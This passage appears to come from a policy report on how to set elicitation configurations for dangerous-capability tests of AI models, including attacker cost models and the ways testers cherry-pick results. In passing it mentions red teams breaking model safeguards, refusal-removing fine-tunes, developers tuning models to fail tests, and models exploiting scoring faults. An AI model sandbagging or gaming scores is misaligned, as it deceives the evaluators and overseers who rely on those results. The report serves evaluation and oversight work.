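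California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how to elicit dangerous capabilities. Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for legislation under which "independent verification organizations" would check AI companies' work. Such a law would still need to specify whether the verifiers or the companies choose the elicitation configurations.

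The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a strong public tester, but it has no legal powers over the companies. It has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (2026) notes that AISI doesn't approve or ban models. In October 2026, AISI published a list of the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, along with plans to develop them with industry.

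AISI can choose its own configurations when a company gives it a model. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, and AISI's director said no organisation outside the US had it. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

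In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about future access, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, 2026). The reported White House request also weakens the argument from accountability, because a government is accountable to its own voters, while the victims of a cyberattack may live in any country.

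### Can public rules keep up?

Critics say public rules change too slowly. When the Code came out, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated with its smaller token budget, it grows about 34-fold in two years. A token limit written into law at the start of that period would be badly out of date by the end. A fixed list of configurations can also encourage companies to prepare for the official test, as carmakers did with emissions tests.

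The Code largely avoids this problem by requiring the state of the art instead of listing configurations. When testers learn that recent models need 50 million tokens on some tasks, the standard rises without an amendment. But this makes the requirement less certain, because a company can argue that its smaller budget was still state of the art, and a regulator that disagrees must prove its case. The chapter's lead drafters wanted the AI Office to publish guidance between reviews, which could set specific, temporary minimums without fixing them in law.

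Another objection is that governments lack the expertise to choose configurations well. The lead drafters praised the AI Office's technical staff but said there were too few of them. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and warned that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. A regulator needs to follow those developments to recognise state-of-the-art elicitation. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes other public-sector obstacles, including rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance.

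The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reported that the AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. The Office can also hire outside evaluators for its own tests, but the rules on independence may shrink an already small pool. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months, and several leading evaluators have just signed agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic.

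AISI is the best evidence that a government can overcome this problem. Its researchers produced the most detailed measurements of how token budgets affect scores, and its red team broke GPT-5.5's safeguards. The Code's lead drafters credit AISI's active recruitment, fast hiring and pay that is unusually high for government. Funding also matters, since the US centre's $10 million would cover only about 40 runs through the 288 configurations on one suite, even if it spent nothing on staff.

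Critics also worry that a rule acceptable to everyone will require very little. Standards bodies usually work by consensus. AISI reported that an international network of ten members, including the EU, the US and the UK, completed its first best-practice guidance on AI evaluation in July 2026. Members with different budgets and interests may agree only on what the weakest of them can manage. Weak standards would also matter in the EU, where, under the Code, companies may be able to rely on international standards for the provisions those standards cover.

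A low minimum does harm when a company treats it as sufficient. The Code repeatedly calls for "at least" the state of the art, which offers some protection, but that wording would help little if regulators accepted a weak standard as proof of compliance.

How far a rule can go also depends on why current practice falls short. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that lack a scientific or technical consensus from those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. There is no consensus on how to score failures that a fix might cure on one task and worsen on another. METR's guidelines allow two treatments, and a standards body that chose one now would be guessing. Stating the token limit is much less controversial, yet most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed did not state it. A regulator could require this without waiting for further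 research.

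## Which prompts, scaffolds, tools, budgets and fine-tuning runs belong in the set

A regulator can require testers to state their token limit even if no one has agreed on what it should be, but eventually someone has to decide which limits, prompts and scaffolds to accept. People who agree that tests should be realistic can still disagree about this because they have different rules for which configurations to allow.

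### Three rules of admissibility

An attacker rule includes any configuration that people who might misuse the model could use. A deployment rule includes those that ordinary customers will use. A comparability rule includes those that testers can apply equally to every model they want to compare. The table applies these rules to four configurations.

| Configuration | Attacker rule | Deployment rule | Comparability rule |
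|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold with 2.5 million tokens per task | Only alongside larger budgets | Only if customers work this way | Yes |
| Released model in Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes, if every model runs in Codex |
| Attack scaffold built for one model | Yes, if the attacker could build it | No | No |
| Version for vetted security staff | No, unless the attacker gets through the vetting | Yes, for those customers | No, unless every developer has an equivalent |

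AISI uses the set-up in the top row to compare models over time. An attacker could also stop at 2.5 million tokens, but would have little reason to when a much longer run costs about $10. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme is an example of the bottom row. It counts under the deployment rule because it has real customers, but a criminal may never get an account.

An advantage of the comparability rule is that nobody has to guess what criminals can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that developers' results are hard to compare because each company elicits its models differently. But a shared set-up can suit some models badly. McFadyen and colleagues point out that even when testers treat all models alike, a low score may reflect the test protocol rather than the model's limits.

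The deployment rule is also fairly easy to check, because a developer knows what it sells. It covers harm that involves no skilled attacker, such as an amateur getting dangerous help from the standard product. But it adds little to the attacker rule as a guide to the most a model can do. Attackers can usually sign up as customers and use almost everything customers can, along with scaffolds and tricks that ordinary customers don't need. The EU Code requires developers to match their elicitation to both likely attackers and expected use.

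That leaves the attacker rule as the best fit for a ceiling claim. Its weakness is that which configurations count depends on who the attacker is. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report recommends that companies state their assumptions about attackers' tools, skills and resources. It also notes that most companies' risk thresholds concern people with little skill. The frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm.

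Even a framework that adopts the attacker rule can be too vague to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed one that ties the resources spent on elicitation to those of the relevant attackers, and gave it 75% on this point. The reviewers wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers had, and how much computing power it spent on fine-tuning. To decide whether a configuration belongs in the set, a tester needs to know at least the attacker's money, time, skills and access to the model, and how many failed attempts the attacker can risk.

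### Prompts

A tester who rewrites a prompt while watching the scores on the test tasks will overstate what the model can do. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts, and the model solves half of all tasks with each of them. On a test of 20 tasks, the model will solve about 15 with the highest-scoring prompt, if the results are independent. With the same prompt, it would solve about 10 of 20 new tasks. The rewritten prompt can also contain hints about particular tasks.

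All three rules therefore exclude wording tuned on the test tasks. They allow wording tuned on separate tasks, because any improvement has to carry over to tasks the tester didn't tune on. METR's guidelines keep a development set apart from the test set for this reason.

The guidelines also cover hints. METR treats a failure as easily fixable if the model lacked a fact that would be useful on almost any task, such as the date or how its tools work. A tester can put such facts in every prompt. If the model needed a hint that helps with only one task, METR counts the failure as a real limit.

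Which prompts belong in the set also depends on what the attacker would know. CVE-Bench's "one-day" prompt describes the flaw that the model must exploit. That is fair when testing whether the model can exploit published flaws, because an attacker can read the same description, but it would invalidate a test of whether the model can find unknown ones.

Real attackers do tune their prompts on the target, and can keep rewording a request until the break-in works. But each rewording is another attempt, which costs money and may alert the victim. A tester can represent this by allowing many attempts and counting them all. A tester who used 50 attempts to find the right wording and then reported a success on the first try would leave out most of the expense and risk of detection.

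### Scaffolds

Public scaffolds are the easiest to decide on. Anyone can download Codex, which is open source, so the set for almost any attacker should include it or a scaffold at least as good.

A scaffold that a developer built and keeps private is harder to classify. Outsiders can't download it, which is a reason to leave it out, but they may build an equivalent, and a developer that left it out would be relying on them not to. A sensible default is to include the scaffold unless the developer can name something in it that attackers couldn't reproduce, such as a connection to the model's internals.

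Whether a custom scaffold belongs depends on the attacker's skill and time. A small group with one good programmer could match the two to three engineer-weeks METR spent on tuning for two models. Coding agents may also lower the skill required, since AISI's red team used Codex to build its scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. But the team were experts who knew what to ask for, so their success doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. Few small groups could match XBOW's hacking platform, which a specialist company built, but a state-backed group might.

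### Tools

Testers may include a tool if the attacker could obtain it. Many hacking tools are free. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report lists Bash, a program for typing commands to a computer, and pwntools, a library for writing exploits, among the tools testers commonly provide. Leaving these out would understate what even an inexperienced attacker with an internet connection could do with the model.

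If a tool costs money, testers should add its price to the cost of the attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for attacking and defending computer systems, did this for web searches and look-ups of who owns an internet address. Testers should leave out any tool that only the victim or the developer has, such as a private copy of the target's source code, unless the attacker could plausibly steal it.

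Web access needs more care because real attackers have it, but a model can also use it to look up the answers to published test tasks. Evaluators can keep it in the set by blocking pages that give away the answers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) kept the browser but blocked websites with solutions to their hacking exercises, as well as pages containing the hidden strings the model had to find. They saw no cheating through the browser afterwards.

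### Budgets and the cost of a success

To compare a token limit with an attacker's means, evaluators have to convert it into money. Companies charge different prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

At those prices, a run of 50 million tokens costs about $47 if 95% are input, and about $131 if only half are. Long agent runs consist mostly of input because the model rereads its record at each step. Companies often charge less for text the model has already processed, and runs that succeed early stop before they reach the limit. AISI's runs on larger models, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost around $10 on average.

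An attack can cost more than a single run because the attacker may need many attempts. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives the cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies this to a task that required a model to exploit a badly used encryption scheme. The model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run, so a success cost

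$3.81 / 0.017 ≈ $224.

A reader who saw only the 1.7% might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task, even though an attacker would probably consider $224 affordable.

The cost per attempt must include failed runs, which often cost more because they continue until they reach the limit. On another of Irregular's tasks, the model succeeded in about 4.2% of runs. Successful runs cost $7.15 each, while the average over all runs was $40.18. Dividing the average over all runs by the success rate gives the correct cost per success, about $965. Using the cost of a successful run instead would give $172, which is far too low.

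At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker needs about 175 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At $3.81 each, those attempts cost about $670, three times the average cost per success.

Frontier models can also find serious attacks for little money outside tests. AISI describes a misconfigured shared computer system on which an ordinary user could reach other users' data by chaining five steps. One frontier model found the whole chain for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

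Irregular proposes this measure for groups with limited money that attack many targets and need only a few successes. It is much less suited to a spy agency attacking one well-guarded system, because the first failure may alert the defenders. For that attacker, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more than the price.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, where nobody is watching. On a live system, the risk of detection would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. The number of attempts a test should allow could therefore depend on the attacker's need to stay hidden as well as on their budget.

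The best token limit for each attempt also depends on the attacker. AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the limit rises, because more runs succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens, at $0.40 per run, and 30% of the time with 50 million, at $10 per run. A success then costs $8 with the small limit and about $33 with the large one. A criminal with many targets would choose the small limit, while an attacker who can tolerate only one failure would choose the large one. The set should include both limits, and the large one is also needed for tasks that the model never solves with fewer tokens.

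Prices also change. Irregular warns that a task costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. Suppose a configuration costs $20,000 per success and the attacker has $5,000. If prices fall tenfold each year, the attacker could afford it in about seven months, possibly before the next full assessment. A decision to exclude a configuration because of its price should therefore have an expiry date. Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars, so readers can recalculate the cost later.

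A larger budget does not always improve a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget barely raised one model's success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. In *Beyond Success Rate*, success on Cybench did rise with spending, but on a test of defensive security work the best-scoring model spent less than some of the others. A tester can fairly leave out a larger budget that has proved useless for a given model and kind of task.

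### Fine-tuning

Whether a fine-tuning run belongs in the set depends on what the training is for. It may only stop the model from refusing, or it may build a dangerous skill, for example by rewarding the model for solving hacking exercises.

A version of the model trained not to refuse usually belongs in a ceiling test, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. Attackers have more ways around refusals than a tester can try, including splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Testing this version gives a quick estimate of what all these methods could achieve together. Wallace and colleagues tested such a version of OpenAI's o3 to estimate an upper bound on what an attacker could get from that closed model.

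Training for skill clearly belongs in the set if the model's weights are public, because anyone with enough computing power can do it. It also belongs if someone could plausibly steal the weights. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model on the company's servers, attackers can pose as customers, so the set should include any harmful training that could get past the company's checks.

In other cases, some would leave skill training out. If the weights are secure and the company offers no fine-tuning, no outsider can create the fine-tuned model, so its score describes a system the attacker will never have. Making it also costs money and gives the company another, more dangerous model to protect.

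METR's guidelines give two reasons to fine-tune a model for testing even when theft is out of the question. First, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools will achieve, and moderate fine-tuning is one way to estimate it. Second, fine-tuning makes cheating harder. A developer could adjust a model so that it fails the specific test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability, and further training may bring that ability back.

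These are good reasons to test a fine-tuned version of a secure hosted model and report its score separately, but weaker reasons to assume an ordinary criminal could achieve that score. Whether one could depends largely on how secure the weights are, which outsiders can rarely judge for themselves.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

The most detailed public example of testing with fine-tuning is the study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says such an assessment should cover the reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

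The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared these versions with other open models and with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" risk threshold.

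Further training raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It made little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model hadn't refused and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Overall, the trained versions scored below o3, and in biology they were at best slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI used these results when deciding to release gpt-oss.

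The researchers used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that better ones might have raised the scores. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The result applies to one model from 2025, so it doesn't show that skill training would add little to a much stronger model today.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and asked OpenAI to clarify what computing power, expertise and data it assumed attackers with few resources would have, which OpenAI did. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted nine of METR's 17.

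METR also mentions a case that OpenAI's definition left out. A biology start-up might do major retraining for legitimate reasons and publish the improved weights. A criminal could download them and benefit from a training budget far beyond their own. A set based on each attacker's private resources will miss configurations that attackers can get for free from someone else.

### Model versions and future methods

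A developer may update a model without changing its name. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. The admissible set should therefore specify the exact version of the model, and results shouldn't carry over automatically to the next version.

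Better elicitation methods may also appear after release. According to AISI, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance by as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. The Frontier Model Forum notes that methods often improve rapidly just after a release, and suggests either leaving a margin for these improvements or treating results as valid for only a limited time. The EU Code also calls for a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later gains.

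Testers can't include methods that don't exist yet, but they can include rough substitutes for them, such as a larger budget than attackers have today. METR's practice of counting easily fixed failures as successes is similar, because it credits the model with improvements that someone else would soon make.

If testers make any allowance beyond that, it is better to add it to the result than to the set of configurations. If a model scores 40% and the tester adds 15 points for future methods, readers should see both numbers so they can dispute the 15 points without doubting the 40%. The size of the allowance is largely a guess, and a large enough allowance would make any model look dangerous.

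A model needs a larger margin if its developer can't withdraw it. If someone finds a powerful new scaffold for a hosted model, the company can test it, tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. For hosted models, having test results expire soon can therefore replace much of the margin. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so its assessment has to allow for years of improvements by other people.

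### Legitimate grounds for exclusion

Invalid scoring is a good reason to exclude a result. A model sometimes gets credit through a shortcut, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring software. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed successes that came from such shortcuts. The tester should remove the faulty runs but keep the configuration, since the same scaffold and budget may also produce real successes.

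Leaked answers also justify exclusion, because a model that remembers a solution hasn't shown that it could find one. METR's guidelines require specific evidence, for example that the model quotes a published solution at length, or reasons badly but still scores highly. An unusually high score isn't enough, because a developer could then dismiss its model's most alarming results as memorised.

Testers can also reasonably exclude duplicates. Two prompts that differ only in punctuation show little about how results depend on the prompt, and running both gives the model extra attempts, which can raise its best score by luck. Before dropping one, a tester should check on separate tasks that the two perform alike, since small changes in wording occasionally matter.

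Cost excludes a configuration from the admissible set only when the attacker can't afford it. If the attacker can afford one run but the tester can't afford the thousands needed for a full test, the configuration stays in the admissible set but is missing from the reported grid, and the tester should list it as untested. Excluding it because of the tester's budget would make the model look safer than the evidence allows.

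A configuration that is too dangerous to test also remains admissible, because an attacker won't avoid it for that reason. Some tests could cause the harm they are meant to measure, for example if a capable hacking agent has an open internet connection or a biology test involves real pathogens. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. A tester can refuse to run such a configuration and use a safer substitute, such as an isolated network or harmless laboratory tasks, but the result is then only a lower bound on the model's capability.

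### A worked example

Suppose a tester wants to know the most that a small criminal group could get from a model hosted on the developer's servers. The group has five members, including one competent programmer, and breaks into the networks of poorly protected small businesses. It can spend a month and $5,000 on AI for each successful break-in. It uses ordinary customer accounts, cannot steal the weights, and can fail often because it has many possible targets. The developer doesn't offer fine-tuning. A run of 50 million tokens costs $10, and every configuration uses hacking tools that are free to download.

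| Configuration | In or out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Released model in Codex, 50 million tokens | In | Anyone can download the scaffold, and $10 is easily affordable |
| Version that doesn't refuse, same scaffold and budget | In | It stands in for jailbreaks that the group might find or buy |
| Custom scaffold that one programmer could build in two weeks | In | The group has the skill and the time |
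| 100 attempts per success, at 50 million tokens each | In | The total is $1,000, and failures cost the group little else |
| 10,000 attempts per success, at 50 million tokens each | Out for now | The total is $100,000, which the group could afford in about 16 months if prices fell tenfold each year |
| Version fine-tuned on hacking exercises | Out | The group has neither the weights nor a fine-tuning service |
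| Version for vetted security staff | Out | The group has only ordinary accounts |
| Prompt tuned on the test tasks | Out | The score would not carry over to new targets |

Several of these answers depend on the attacker. For a state-backed group that had stolen the weights, the set would include the fine-tuned version, and also the 10,000 attempts if the group could make them without being noticed. The set would exclude the prompt tuned on the test tasks for every attacker, because scores on tasks used for tuning don't reliably measure the model's capability.

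The developer is most likely to dispute the version that doesn't refuse. If its safeguards would stop this group, testing that version overstates the danger from the product on sale. But the developer would need a separate test to show that they would, and GPT-5.5's safeguards failed such a test when AISI's red team attacked them.

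## How a reported set can be cherry-picked, and what would reveal it

Even when everyone agrees on which configurations are admissible, a tester can mislead readers by publishing results from only some of them. A tester can prune the reported grid, on purpose or not, by leaving out strong configurations, which mainly distorts the highest score. A tester can also pad the grid with weak or nearly identical configurations, which distorts the median.

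### Pruning and padding

Call the full set of configurations G and the reported part S. The best configuration in S also belongs to G, so the best score in G must be at least as high:

max(S) ≤ max(G).

Leaving configurations out can therefore lower the highest score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

Suppose a tester runs three scaffolds with four token limits on 100 hacking tasks, and treats a score of 40% or more as dangerous. The scores in this example are invented.

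| Scaffold | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| B | 12% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| C | 14% | 22% | 36% | 52% |

Only scaffold C with 100 million tokens crosses the danger line. The next table shows what readers would see if the tester reported a different grid.

| Reported grid | Configurations | Highest score | Median score |
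|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12 | 52% | 21% |
| Without scaffold C | 8 | 34% | 19% |
| Without scaffold C at 100 million tokens | 11 | 36% | 20% |
| Without any runs at 100 million tokens | 9 | 36% | 18% |
| Everything, plus twelve configurations that score 5% | 24 | 52% | 7.5% |

Dropping scaffold C lowers the highest score from well above the danger line to below it, but lowers the median by only two points. Leaving out just one cell has almost the same effect.

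Padding the grid with low-scoring configurations leaves the highest score at 52% but cuts the median by almost two-thirds. A tester could then truthfully report that a typical configuration in the grid solves 7.5% of the tasks. Padding can also make a model look more dangerous, which might suit an evaluator who benefits from alarming results. Twelve near-copies of scaffold C at 100 million tokens would raise the median to 52%. Because the median depends on how many configurations of each type the tester included, it is a poor basis for a claim about the most a model can do.

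Even if a report leaves out some configurations, the remaining results can show that the model might score higher. Without scaffold C, readers would still see scaffold B rise from 26% to 34% when the token limit doubled from 50 to 100 million. A careful reader could tell from that rise that 34% was only a lower bound, even without knowing that scaffold C existed. Another gain of the same size would bring the score to 42%.

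A selective tester can have even more set-ups to choose from in a real grid. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 test set-ups, all of which an honest evaluator could defend. The set-ups differed in the order of the answer options, the prompt format and the scoring method. Some scored the answer the model wrote, while others scored the option it gave the highest probability.

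Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up, including Mixtral 8x7B, which came 11th under the standard one. A developer free to choose which set-up to publish could have truthfully advertised any of those four models as the best of the group. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, so the range may be different in tests of hacking or biology.

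### Omissions in good faith

An honest tester can also leave out the dangerous configuration by chance. If the tester can run only eight of the twelve configurations and picks them at random, the chance of missing it is one in three.

Choosing configurations at random would be a poor strategy here, because every scaffold improved with more tokens. Running all three scaffolds with 100 million tokens each would certainly find the dangerous configuration. Since one long run can supply the scores at smaller limits, the tester would get the other nine results with little extra work. This would work less well where extra tokens make little difference, as METR found for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

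Software faults can also remove results from a grid. Suppose scaffold C tends to crash late in very long runs. A tester who left the cell for those runs blank would report a highest score of 36%. Starace's comparison of scaffolds had a milder version of this problem, since most of the runs he lost came from the two planning scaffolds.

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe the same habit in computational social science. Complex statistical models often fail to run under some combinations of settings, and researchers usually switch to settings that work and don't mention the failures. Linde and colleagues recommend reporting the failed combinations. In a capability test, readers who saw "crashed" in the cell for scaffold C at 100 million tokens would learn that nobody knows how high the model can score.

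Uneven checking is harder to notice. A tester who hopes for a low score may accept a low score immediately but check a high one for mistakes. Most tests contain some mistakes, so the tester will often find a reason to remove the high score. Each removal may be correct, but errors that lowered other scores will remain because nobody looked for them.

### When the highest score is too high

Chance creates the opposite error. Suppose all twelve configurations have a true score of 30%, meaning that they would solve 30% of an endless supply of similar tasks. On a test of 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is

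√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of twelve such scores will on average be about 1.63 standard errors above the true one:

30% + 1.63 × 4.6 points ≈ 37.5%.

There is also about a 22% chance that at least one configuration will reach the 40% danger line, although none is really that good.

The tester can correct this by running the winning configuration again on new tasks and reporting the new score, which will average 30%. Repeating the same 100 tasks is less reliable because it removes only the luck that varies from run to run. If those tasks happened to suit that configuration, they will suit it again.

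In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how much results can vary when the same test is repeated. Yorke used GPT-4.1 to judge which of two models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts. Repeating the standard set-up changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about a point, but the three repeats placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28. Publishing only the second run would have raised the model four places by chance.

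Other set-ups were much more stable, with as few as 2% of outcomes changing. Yorke therefore recommends repeating every set-up, because one set-up's stability is a poor guide to another's.

A tester can abuse reruns by repeating only the tests that gave unwelcome results. Suppose the danger line is 40% and a configuration's true score is 42%. On each new set of 100 tasks, it has about a 30% chance of scoring below the line. A tester who tries three times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one score below 40% to publish. To prevent this, testers should decide on the number of reruns before seeing any results and report them all.

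Suspecting that a high score was lucky is a reason to rerun the configuration, but a poor reason to delete it. In the invented grid, scaffold C scored 52%, which is 12 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, above the danger line. Luck could explain that gap, but a second test would be a much better way to find out than arguing about it.

The highest score can understate what an attacker could achieve even when the tester reports every configuration tested. With 100 million tokens, scaffold B solves 34% of the tasks and scaffold C solves 52%, but they may solve different ones, so together they could solve anywhere from 52% to 86%. An attacker who can tell whether a break-in worked could try one scaffold and, if it failed, the other.

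Counting a question as correct if the model gets it right under any set-up is misleading when the model can guess. In Parupudi's tests, Gemma 4 31B answered 98% of the questions correctly under at least one of the 26 set-ups, though its best single set-up scored 89%. A model guessing at random on four-option questions would get 99.9% of them right at least once in 26 attempts. The method suits tasks where a guess is very unlikely to succeed, such as recovering a hidden string from a locked computer.

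### The dispute over social media and teenagers

Psychologists have already disagreed over which analyses belong in a specification curve. Orben's *Improving Transparency* used three surveys from the US and the UK, covering 355,358 adolescents, to examine whether those who use more digital technology have lower well-being. Her analyses varied in how they measured well-being, which uses of technology they counted, and whether they adjusted for differences such as family background.

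These choices gave 372 reasonable analyses for one survey, 40,966 for another and 603,979,752 for the third, of which Orben ran 20,004. The median links between technology use and well-being were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032. A link of −0.035 means that well-being was 0.035 standard deviations lower when technology use was one standard deviation higher. She concluded that effects this small probably didn't justify a change in policy.

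In 2022, critics of these results, first published in 2019, reran the analysis on the same surveys. With the original choices, they got the original results. They then made four changes:

- They examined particular activities, such as social media, separately from general screen time, which included television.
- They analysed boys and girls separately.
- They stopped adjusting for factors that might be part of how technology causes harm.
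- They gave each measure of well-being equal weight, so that one with many parts couldn't dominate.

For girls, the median links between social media use and mental health now ranged from −0.11 to −0.24. These were about three to seven times the largest of Orben's medians, and the critics thought them large enough to matter in practice. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, had made a similar complaint about a separate study by Orben and Przybylski, listing six decisions that they believed had made the link look smaller.

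The two sides disagreed about which analyses answered the question. The critics could reproduce the original curve, and Orben had published separate results for different types of technology. In the UK survey, for example, the median link was −0.056 for social media alone and −0.032 overall. A reader interested only in social media could see that the overall median wasn't the figure they needed.

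The UK survey also shows how a grid can be padded unintentionally. Teenagers answered 24 questions about their well-being, while their caregivers answered 25. Orben treated the average of every combination of questions as a separate analysis, so each extra question doubled the number of combinations. Because of the caregivers' one extra question, their answers made up two-thirds of the 604 million analyses.

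This imbalance could have affected the median, because the link was close to zero in caregivers' answers and −0.046 in the teenagers' own. Orben divided her 20,004 analyses almost equally between the two sources, which was sensible but still a decision about how much weight to give each. Orben acknowledges that bias, experience and limits on computing power influence which analyses researchers include.

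A grid of configurations can become unbalanced in the same way. If a tester runs a weak scaffold at ten different token limits and a strong one at two, the weak scaffold supplies most of the results, so the median mainly reflects that scaffold's performance.

### When choices are interchangeable

Medians are most useful when every option in the grid answers the same question equally well. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that researchers have little guidance on how to judge whether that is true. Two options may measure different things, estimate different effects or differ in precision. If researchers treat them as interchangeable, many bad analyses can obscure a good one.

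It is hard to judge which factors to adjust for. Orben adjusted for closeness to parents, among others. This hides part of the harm if heavy social media use damages teenagers' relationships with their parents and so makes them unhappy. But if distant parents make teenagers unhappy and also lead them to spend more time online, failing to adjust exaggerates the harm. Simulations in *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) illustrate how ignoring such outside causes can bias the conclusions. In Orben's UK data, the adjustments shrank the median link from −0.068 to −0.005.

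Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend classifying decisions by whether researchers have a principled reason to treat the options as equivalent, a principled reason not to, or neither. If researchers have neither, they should present the analysis as exploratory.

For a ceiling claim, two prompts that differ only in layout are probably equivalent, and a tester could reasonably average their scores. A limit of 1 million tokens isn't equivalent to one of 100 million, because the smaller limit is a worse way to find the most a model can do. If it's uncertain whether the relevant attacker could build scaffold C, the tester can report 34% for attackers who couldn't and 52% for those who could, which is more informative than any single figure for the whole grid.

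### Gringras's preregistered study

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, doesn't remove these choices. Gringras preregistered the main part of his study of scaffolds, including his list of 29 choices. He planned a curve of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the main curve had only 18, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. The wider, exploratory curve had 384. He published a list of nine points on which the finished study might differ from his plan, so readers can see that he reduced the number.

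His main analysis covered 60,112 answers on four safety benchmarks. The table gives the average change in the share of safe answers compared with using no scaffold.

| Scaffold | How it works | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons and can use simple tools | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits up the question, answers the parts separately and combines the results | −7.3 |

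Much of the drop with map-reduce may come from the way the test works. This scaffold usually leaves out the answer options when it splits up a question, so the model worked on the parts without them. It received the options again when it combined the results and chose a final answer.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average change across all the models tested was only 0.4 points. Someone could have reported a single model's result to claim that the scaffold makes flattery much worse or much better, or only the average to claim that it makes no difference.

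The effect of map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18 specifications in the main curve. For the multi-agent scaffold, Gringras's main estimate was a slight fall in safety, but 74.2% of the specifications in the wider curve showed a significant improvement. A researcher who published only one of these results could have misled readers about how strong the evidence was in either direction.

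The scoring method also mattered. Gringras used an AI model to judge whether answers on one benchmark were refusals. A simple keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

The study tested bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals, so it can't show how much a scaffold changes a model's ability to hack or to help make a weapon. It also mainly measures average effects. A claim about the most a model can do needs the highest score, and none of his curves came from a search for that. The study is still evidence that a long, public list of choices doesn't settle which ones a researcher will vary.

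### Removing runs for good reason

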